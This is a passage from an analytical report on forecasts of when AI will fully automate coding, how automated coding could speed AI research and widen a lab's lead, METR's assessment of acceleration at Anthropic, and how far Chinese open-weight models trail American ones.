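Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025 in response to feedback, moving their medians to 2029 and 2030. In December the AI Futures Project replaced them with a single model, whose central date for the superhuman coder was 2032. The group said most of the change came from better modeling of how partly automated research speeds itself up, and less of it from new evidence about AI. Lifland's own median for full coding automation was mid-2032, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085.

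The forecast dates soon began to move earlier. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's forecast had moved by a similar amount.

### Forecasting from uplift

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues based a forecast on their preferred measure, coding uplift. They assume that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the added part has to reach 19. The time this takes is the doubling time in months multiplied by log₂(19 ÷ (uplift today − 1)).

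Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. The part of the uplift above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, ending in May 2028. With Anthropic's survey figure of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait is nine months from the April survey, ending in January 2027.

| Uplift at the start | Doubling time | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
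|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 |

The starting point affects the result much more than the exact threshold does. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, as the group's full model does, adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's calculation. Starting from the top of METR's range rather than the average answer in Anthropic's survey changes the result by about 20 months, even with the same doubling time.

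The doubling time is uncertain too. Anthropic's surveys suggest that the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was ahead of the company's usual trend. They argue that even if employees exaggerate the uplift, they can report its growth correctly as long as the exaggeration doesn't grow. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

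Expecting a steady trend also means assuming that the last coding tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thinks the trend could slow if agents' judgment and trustworthiness improve more slowly than their technical skill. The group's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that the uplift method gave about the same date as two others, one based on time horizons and one on the revenue of the leading AI company. But he supplied the estimates for all three, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit what they already believed.

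Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR, published in February 2026, is a useful check on the AI Futures Project's model. It has eight adjustable numbers instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks almost instantly, so the remaining tasks determine how long the work takes. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, the speedup is 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work therefore doubles people's speed, and a 20-fold speedup requires automating 95% of it.

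Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research work in January 2026. In the model, this share rises as AI improves, along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. The median simulation passes 99% in 2032. This threshold is higher than the uplift method's 95% and covers all AI research, so the 2032 date doesn't contradict an earlier date for coding alone.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

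### The November 2026 update

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody substantially slowed development. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

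They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, late 2027 by extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates, and mid-2028 by extending employees' reports of their own productivity. They also ran their main model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the present speedup. Half of those had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

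The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. Before the METR assessment, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. Keeping only the simulations that matched the present doesn't fix a model that gave the present such a low probability, and the group hadn't established what went wrong. When the group also required the simulations to match a smaller speedup in May, the predicted date moved later. The forecasters said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors.

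Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks the group has moved its own too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Unless someone slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A superhuman AI researcher would have to both write code and choose experiments, so the group's forecast implies that an Automated Coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027. It doesn't necessarily imply a superhuman coder, which would have to be much more capable than an Automated Coder.

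Together, these forecasts make an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028 a serious possibility, but they don't support a precise date. The central estimates have moved by years, both earlier and later, since April 2025, and the latest move was based mainly on evidence from one company.

### How anyone would know

A company could reach the Automated Coder milestone without any contest result or time horizon showing it. The clearest evidence would come from the company giving some of its own projects to agents with no software engineers, and similar projects to engineers with no AI. Researchers would still decide which experiments to run. If the agents delivered at least as much working code across every kind of project, the company would have an Automated Coder.

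The comparison would have to include the awkward work, because agents could do well on average and still be unable to do a few tasks. Without engineers to do those tasks, research would stop.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer in its November report was 40%. The question comes close to the definition of an Automated Coder, for which the equivalent answer would be all of the software engineers. Getting from 40% to that point may be harder than reaching 40%, because a team would first give up the people whose work agents already do well.

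Showing that an AI system is a superhuman coder would also require figures for its speed and compute use. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October. For each of the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was at least $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million over a working year.

A company that built a superhuman coding agent would probably know before outsiders did. In 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best models inside companies were about a month ahead of public ones, and possibly as much as six months. Companies can also withhold evidence, and Anthropic withheld most of what METR found most informative. One of the better public signs is how often agents succeed at OpenAI's hardest engineering work, such as work on the code that runs its finished models. In October, agents still failed at three-quarters of that work.

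## How much automated coding widens a lead

A company whose agents write code 30 times as fast as its best engineer won't improve its models 30 times as fast, because AI research also needs chips, good ideas and time, which coding agents don't directly supply. How far ahead the company gets depends on how much these other needs slow its research and how soon a rival has similar agents.

### From code to a better model

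Suppose a researcher suspects that a change in the training procedure would let a model learn more from the same data. The researcher decides which version of the idea to test, and an agent writes the code. The company runs the experiment on some of its chips, and the run can take minutes or weeks. Someone then reads the results and decides whether to drop the idea, adjust it or try it on a larger model. Most ideas fail. The company combines the ones that work in a full training run, and if that goes well it has a better model, which can help with the next round of research.

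Coding agents speed up the writing, debugging and monitoring of experiments, but they don't add chips, which experiments use in large numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If agents write ten times as many experiments, most will have to wait for compute, and someone with research taste will have to decide which ones go first.

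Faster coding doesn't shorten the training run either. If algorithms improve at four times the usual rate, a three-month run that starts today will finish when the company knows a year's worth of new tricks, and the run can't use any of them. A company can respond with shorter and more frequent runs. Training time doesn't seem to be holding Anthropic back much at present, since it finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

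Some improvements run out. If the low-level programs that do a model's calculations already use a chip at half its theoretical capacity, perfect programs would only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most with this kind of work, where a computer can quickly check whether a change helped. Progress could therefore come in a burst that ends when the parts that are easy to improve are close to their limits and the hard parts have barely improved.

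### The bottleneck formula

The simplest estimate treats a research project as a fixed amount of coding plus a fixed amount of everything else. If c is the share of research time spent coding, and s is how many times faster coding becomes, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

In a 100-day project with 50 days of coding, agents that code 30 times as fast would reduce the coding to less than two days but leave the other 50 days unchanged. The project would take about 52 days, a speed-up of 1.9. If coding took 80 of the 100 days, the project would shrink to about 23 days, a speed-up of 4.4.

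Even faster agents would add little. If coding took no time at all, the speed-ups would be twofold and fivefold, a limit described by Amdahl's law. For agents that are 30 times as fast to speed up research tenfold, coding would have to take up 93% of research time before the agents were introduced.

The formula is probably too pessimistic, because people work differently when code takes less effort to write. They can try an idea on many small models before starting a large run, or have agents build tools that help them interpret results. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a Cobb–Douglas function, which here gives an overall speed-up of s^c. At s = 30, the overall speed-up is 5.5 if coding took half the time and 15 if it took 80%.

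Some evidence bears on which formula is closer to the truth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, points out that this is impossible under the bottleneck formula if researchers used to spend half their time coding. Under that formula, each project needs its usual amount of code and the company can't finish projects more than twice as fast, so it can't produce more than twice as much code. The Cobb–Douglas version allows the eightfold increase and implies that each researcher gets √8, or about 2.8, times as much done. Kwa found that this number hardly changes under different assumptions about how easily code replaces other work.

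All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Because code is easier to produce, people also take on work they would once have skipped. One engineer who commented on Kwa's post said that agents let the team test more product ideas, but that it found good ones about as often as before. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5-fold, which would leave Kwa's argument very weak. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive.

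More productive researchers still share the same chips. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers get 2.8 times as much done and compute stays fixed, research goes 1.8 times as fast. To double research speed, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive.

The table applies these formulas to agents that code 30 times as fast as people.

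| Assumption | Half of research time was coding | 80% was coding |
|---|---|---|
| Every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Cheap code can replace some of the other work | 5.5 | 15 |
| Cheap code can replace other work, but compute for experiments is fixed | 2.5 | 4.5 |

### Why AI 2027 has a multiplier of only 4

By the arithmetic above, OpenBrain's progress multiplier of 4 is, if anything, a little high, though it may seem low for a company with a superhuman coder. It is most plausible if coding used to take up most of a researcher's time.

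In the AI 2027 scenario, too few chips for experiments and too little research taste limit how much automated coding speeds up research. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, quotes the AI 2027 forecasters' view that returns to coding diminish sharply unless the choice of experiments also improves. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 to 25 only as its agents acquire research taste. A lead from coding alone would therefore be far smaller than the one in the scenario.

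### What a six-month lead turns into

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it gets a superhuman coder, and half of ordinary progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute. A progress multiplier of 4 applies only to the algorithmic half, so the leader progresses at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 times the ordinary speed.

Over the next six months, the leader makes 15 months of ordinary progress. The follower, still at ordinary speed, makes six months' worth, which brings it to where the leader was when the leader got its superhuman coder. The capability gap grows from six months of ordinary progress to 15.

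If the follower gets an equally good coding agent and speeds up just as much, the gap stops growing. Both companies then move at 2.5 times the ordinary speed, so the follower covers 15 months of ordinary progress in six months. It is still six months behind on the calendar, as it was at the start.

The calendar lag itself grows if the follower speeds up less than the leader, which a shortage of chips could cause. Automation makes such a shortage matter more. While people do the research, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips can partly compensate by hiring good engineers, and under Greenblatt's rule it would get about 54% as much done as the leader. When agents do the work, the follower can also run only a quarter as many agents, so its output could fall as low as 25% of the leader's.

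If the shortage limits the follower's multiplier to 2, its overall speed is 1.5. One year after the leader's milestone, the gap is then 21 months of ordinary progress and the lag is more than eight months. After two years, the gap is 33 months of ordinary progress and the lag is 13 months.

Diminishing returns limit how far agents can widen the lead. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so companies have needed ever more effort to keep the same pace. Suppose agents raise the leader's effort fourfold and then get no better. Algorithms at first improve up to four times as fast, but each discovery makes the next one harder, and the pace gradually falls back to normal. The leader's algorithms eventually become four times as efficient as they would have been without the agents. At a tripling each year, that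 is worth about 15 months of algorithmic progress (ln 4 ÷ ln 3 = 1.26 years), or seven and a half months of overall progress. The leader never gains more than that from this one improvement, and the follower later gains just as much.

Each cell in the table gives the capability gap in months of ordinary progress, followed by the calendar lag in months. The last column uses the simplest version of the model, in which algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to effort divided by its current level.

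| Months after the leader's milestone | Follower later speeds up equally | Follower has less compute | Equal speed-up, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| 6 | 15 / 6 | 15 / 6 | 10.5 / 6 |
| 12 | 15 / 6 | 21 / 8.4 | 7.5 / 6 |
| 24 | 15 / 6 | 33 / 13.2 | 6.4 / 6 |

With diminishing returns, the leader's extra advantage is largest around the time the follower gets its own superhuman coder, and most of it is gone within another year, so a government that hoped to use the lead would have to act quickly.

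### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

These calculations all assume that the agents stop improving after the milestone, but in AI 2027 they keep improving. At a multiplier of 25, the leader would progress at 13 times the ordinary speed, and a six-month lag would equal six and a half years of progress at the ordinary speed.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress could keep getting faster even if the company adds no staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make better models, which make research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, through this loop, to a further improvement of more than 1%.

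The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers. The first is the long-run return to research, which they put at about 1 because effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at the same rate. The second is how much a model's ability rises as algorithms improve. They put this at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is how much more research a company gets done with a model that scores one point higher, and there is almost no direct evidence about it. For the product to exceed 1, this third number has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

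Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this test, Anthropic would have a self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The real figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear effect on productivity. If Anthropic's engineers now work four times as fast, as they said in a survey, each point raised their speed by about 9%. Even 9% is a high estimate, because the engineers probably overstated their speedup and because engineering is only part of research.

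But 9% is an average over more than a year, during which agents went from being of doubtful help to being used daily, so the effect was probably larger at the end of that period than at the start. In a note on the paper, two of its authors, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), say they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

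The strength of the loop matters more for the race than the exact multiplier of the first superhuman coder. If the loop is weak, the gap grows and then shrinks, as in the last column of the table, but if it is strong, the gap keeps growing even when the follower stays exactly six months behind.

The loop could also be strong for only some abilities. Agents might get much better at work a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but not much better at open-ended work. The leader could then be years ahead in the checkable work and only months ahead in the rest.

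### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up work at an AI developer comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz published from METR's report, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, surveys of its teams and about 15 interviews with important staff.

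METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI, though METR considers this number very uncertain too. Most of the help so far comes from AI assisting people, and few contributions are fully autonomous.

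If half of ordinary progress comes from algorithms, and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in overall speed, these figures suggest that AI is making Anthropic's algorithms improve about 2.6 times as fast. That is much closer to AI 2027's progress multiplier of 4 than one might expect from agents that mainly assist people. Either AI already helps with much more than coding, or a true superhuman coder would speed up progress more than the scenario assumed, or the index overstates the speed of progress.

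METR takes the last possibility seriously. The index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also gives reasons the estimate might be too low, including the chance that further automation is already speeding up progress again.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers a rival explanation for faster progress across the industry. Progress sped up on three of its four measures. The best fit gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, a separate trend two to three times as steep. A better training method can produce that kind of acceleration without AI doing any research. But reasoning models were common well before October 2025, so they can't easily explain a further speed-up after that date. METR, however, thinks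 that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

The evidence from Anthropic's staff is weaker. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed.

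Outsiders can check very little of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also had some disagreements.

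The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Much of the difference came from unreleased models. Scores for public models alone could be read as steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared.

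Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had probably crossed it. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

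McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. METR also reviewed the company's August risk report and found that it understated the speedup at the time.

### Evidence on research taste

A superhuman coder would be much less limited if it could also choose experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models do this on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designs an experiment, a coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so being better at programming gives a model no advantage.

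Researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 with the best human attempt on each. They measured taste by how much computing an entrant's experiments use before it reaches a given score, so an entrant that needs half as much as another has twice the taste.

This kind of taste has the same effect as extra chips. Under Greenblatt's rule, getting twice as much out of each unit of compute would speed up research by about 37%, even with no further gain in coding.

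Models already seem to have some research taste. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making AI research decisions. Its Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In AI 2027, human scientists supply the taste until after the superhuman coder arrives. If models can already supply some of it, the first superhuman coder could have a multiplier well above 4.

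The evidence isn't strong enough to assume that. Anthropic was testing its own model. TasteVal has only eight problems, and the best of a few recruited experts may be less skilled than the people who direct research at a leading company.

TasteVal also gives every entrant the problem to work on, so it doesn't test how well they choose which problems a company should devote its chips to for the next six months. That skill may be more valuable than the one TasteVal tests.

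### Is compute a hard limit?

The argument for a hard limit is that researchers have to run experiments to learn their results, and beyond some point extra labour only lengthens the queue of experiments waiting for chips. If labour and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, a million more coders would add nothing without more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also discuss research by Gundlach and others showing that algorithmic progress has depended heavily on scale, with many improvements helping large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version, a model's ability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company has more chips. Agents could then discover years' worth of algorithms that nobody could yet use. Such algorithms would also be hard to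 test with little compute, because their benefits would not show up in small experiments.

One reply is that researchers may have found improvements that work at large scale because they were looking for them. Companies were adding compute every year and had little reason to search for methods that make the most of a fixed amount. A huge, cheap research workforce could search for such methods.

How companies use their own chips also suggests that labour is still valuable. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI could have used those chips to run experiments, so it evidently thought the agents would contribute more. The figure doesn't measure how much the agents sped up its work, and the share may have grown from almost nothing.

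METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic from progressing over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as new information arrived, and isn't confident in the conclusion.

A hard limit looks unlikely at today's speeds, since Anthropic has sped up without faster growth in training compute, but this is weak evidence about much higher speeds. Under the bottleneck formula, a company that can't speed up a fifth of its work can double its overall pace fairly easily but can never go more than five times as fast. A multiplier of 2.6 is therefore consistent with a ceiling of either 5 or 25.

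A hard limit would reduce the leader's speed-up, but it wouldn't necessarily help the follower, because the company with fewer chips would reach it first.

### What would settle it

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between paying staff, running experiments and running agents, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. Tracking these figures over time would show whether the feedback loop is nearing the point where it sustains itself.

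A company could test directly whether compute limits research by randomly giving some teams more labour, some more chips and some both, then comparing their progress. If extra labour helped only the teams that also got extra chips, compute would be the bottleneck. Using people for the extra labour would be expensive, but agents could supply it instead. A cheaper but less reliable test would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

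Kwa suggests testing how much of the eightfold increase in code is useful by having agents delete every unnecessary line from large samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. If a much larger share of the AI code disappeared, the productivity estimates would have to come down.

None of these tests would show how much a follower speeds up. METR examined only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of a Chinese developer. If Chinese companies haven't sped up as much as Anthropic, the calendar lag should already be growing. Anthropic redacted the causes of its speed-up because it thought other developers could use them, which is weak evidence that followers could later speed up the same way.

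## How far behind Chinese developers are, and the part chips play

In early December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best commercially available American models. On hacking tasks, the latest estimate of the gap is six to seven months. Chinese developers also have far fewer chips, and the shortage will hurt them more once agents do most of the research.

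Nearly all of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. They don't directly compare China with the United States, but they are still a fair measure of how far behind Chinese developers are, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the closed leaders.

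### The estimates side by side

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains for comparing models over time. It finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open-weight model's score. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

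When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. Over the next 29 days neither model changed, but the lag grew by 29 days, because on this measure a follower falls a day further behind every day until it releases something better. The lag is therefore shorter just after a Chinese release than just before the next one.

Epoch AI averaged the lag on its Capabilities Index from January to May 2026, which gives a steadier estimate. The difference in ability over that period was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a difference of 5 points on 1 September. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also estimated the lag from METR's time horizons.

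Two other estimates cover only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry uses a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
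| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |

These figures don't clearly show that China is catching up. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so that lag has shrunk. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the lag in general ability was about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than in May 2026.

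The gap in ability can also widen while the lag shortens, if models are improving faster. Mozilla calculated that with a lag of 4.4 months, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, assuming that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, the same lag means tasks 2.3 times as long.

### Why the answers differ

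How far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trails the leading models depends on the test. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which is not the index Raschka uses. AISI put it five months behind on a set of 70 short hacking tasks. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than a model that was released seven months earlier and hadn't been among the leaders. The US government's testing centre put V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

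The simulated attack has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each step depends on the ones before. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, up to step 11, then stalled.

AISI treats its long tests as weaker evidence than its short ones because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. If it's the latter, the longer lag matters for coding too, since coding agents also have to sustain long plans.

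### Coding and agent tasks

Chinese models match or beat American ones on many coding tests. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 lists scores for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beside those of American models available in October (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Inc. Russia reports that Moonshot ran the tests itself.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
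|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| SWE Marathon | 51.7 | 45.6 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
| DeepSWE | 75.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Program Bench | 31.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| PostTrain Bench | 36.5 | 44.6 | 41.9 | 43.8 |

K3.1 Pro beats all three American models on two of these tests and almost ties for first on another. But it scores less than half as much as Opus 5.5 on Program Bench. It also trails all three American models on PostTrain Bench, where agents have to improve another model by training it further. That test resembles the work that would speed up AI research more than the other four do.

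The American scores may be a little low because they include fallbacks, meaning that a different model may have answered some of the requests. A DeepSeek model has one of the highest scores on DeepSWE, 77.0, but does much worse than K3.1 Pro on most of the other tests, so a lead of a point or two on DeepSWE is weak evidence that a model is better overall.

Other testers also find Chinese models strong at coding. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that GLM-5.2 almost matched Claude Opus 4.7 and trailed Opus 4.8 by roughly four points on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, with every model in the same harness.

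Agent Arena ranks models from ordinary users' real sessions, using signs such as whether the user confirmed that the task was done, complained or had to correct the agent. IT之家 reports that after more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall. It was still a large improvement on K3. The ranking covers office work and chat as well as coding, so it doesn't contradict the test scores, but it suggests that they overstate how close the model is to the leading models in everyday use.

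### The Kimi K3 episode

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within hours it became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It also ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

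Moonshot's own claims were more modest than some headlines. The company admitted that K3 trailed both American models overall, according to Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI*.

A week later the excitement had faded. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* called the early technical verdict "meh" and said that K3 used far more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, than its American counterparts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 76.2% for the leading American models. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all the steps once in ten attempts, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 on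 average.

In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and more likely six. He attributed much of its improvement to its size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), making it the largest open-weight model so far. An early score on the Epoch Capabilities Index put it exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 looked like a leap because a single release contained several months of steady progress.

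By September K3 had fallen to ninth in Artificial Analysis's index. Newer models had overtaken it, but Artificial Analysis had also changed the index's tests, so the fall doesn't measure how far Moonshot had slipped behind its competitors.

K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October. It is K3 with further training, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The American companies then made further progress, and at the start of December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

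On the same test of turning flaws into attacks, Moonshot reported 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, close to what the leading American models had scored in July. By the time it did, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 100%. If the results are comparable, Moonshot took about three months to get that close to the July scores.

### What public comparisons miss

American companies have models they haven't released, and Raschka warns that closed models may have reached each score in private before they reached it in public. Such a delay can add months to the estimated lag, as it does with Mythos. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. But Anthropic had finished training the original Mythos by January, three months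 before the announcement, so the lag is at least eight months when counted from then.

Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. If the best unreleased American model is three months ahead of the best public American one, and the best unreleased Chinese model is one month ahead of the best public Chinese one, then a public lag of three months means an actual lag of five. Nobody outside the companies knows how large these leads are. The comparison may also get harder. Inc. Russia reports that since 16 October Beijing has required companies to register exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models. If Chinese companies publish fewer of their best models, estimates based on open weights will make China look further behind than it is.

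Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, either deliberately or by accident when the answers are in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open-weight models are four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Some of the difference may be due to the subjects the tests cover, but one would also expect it if open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than other developers do.

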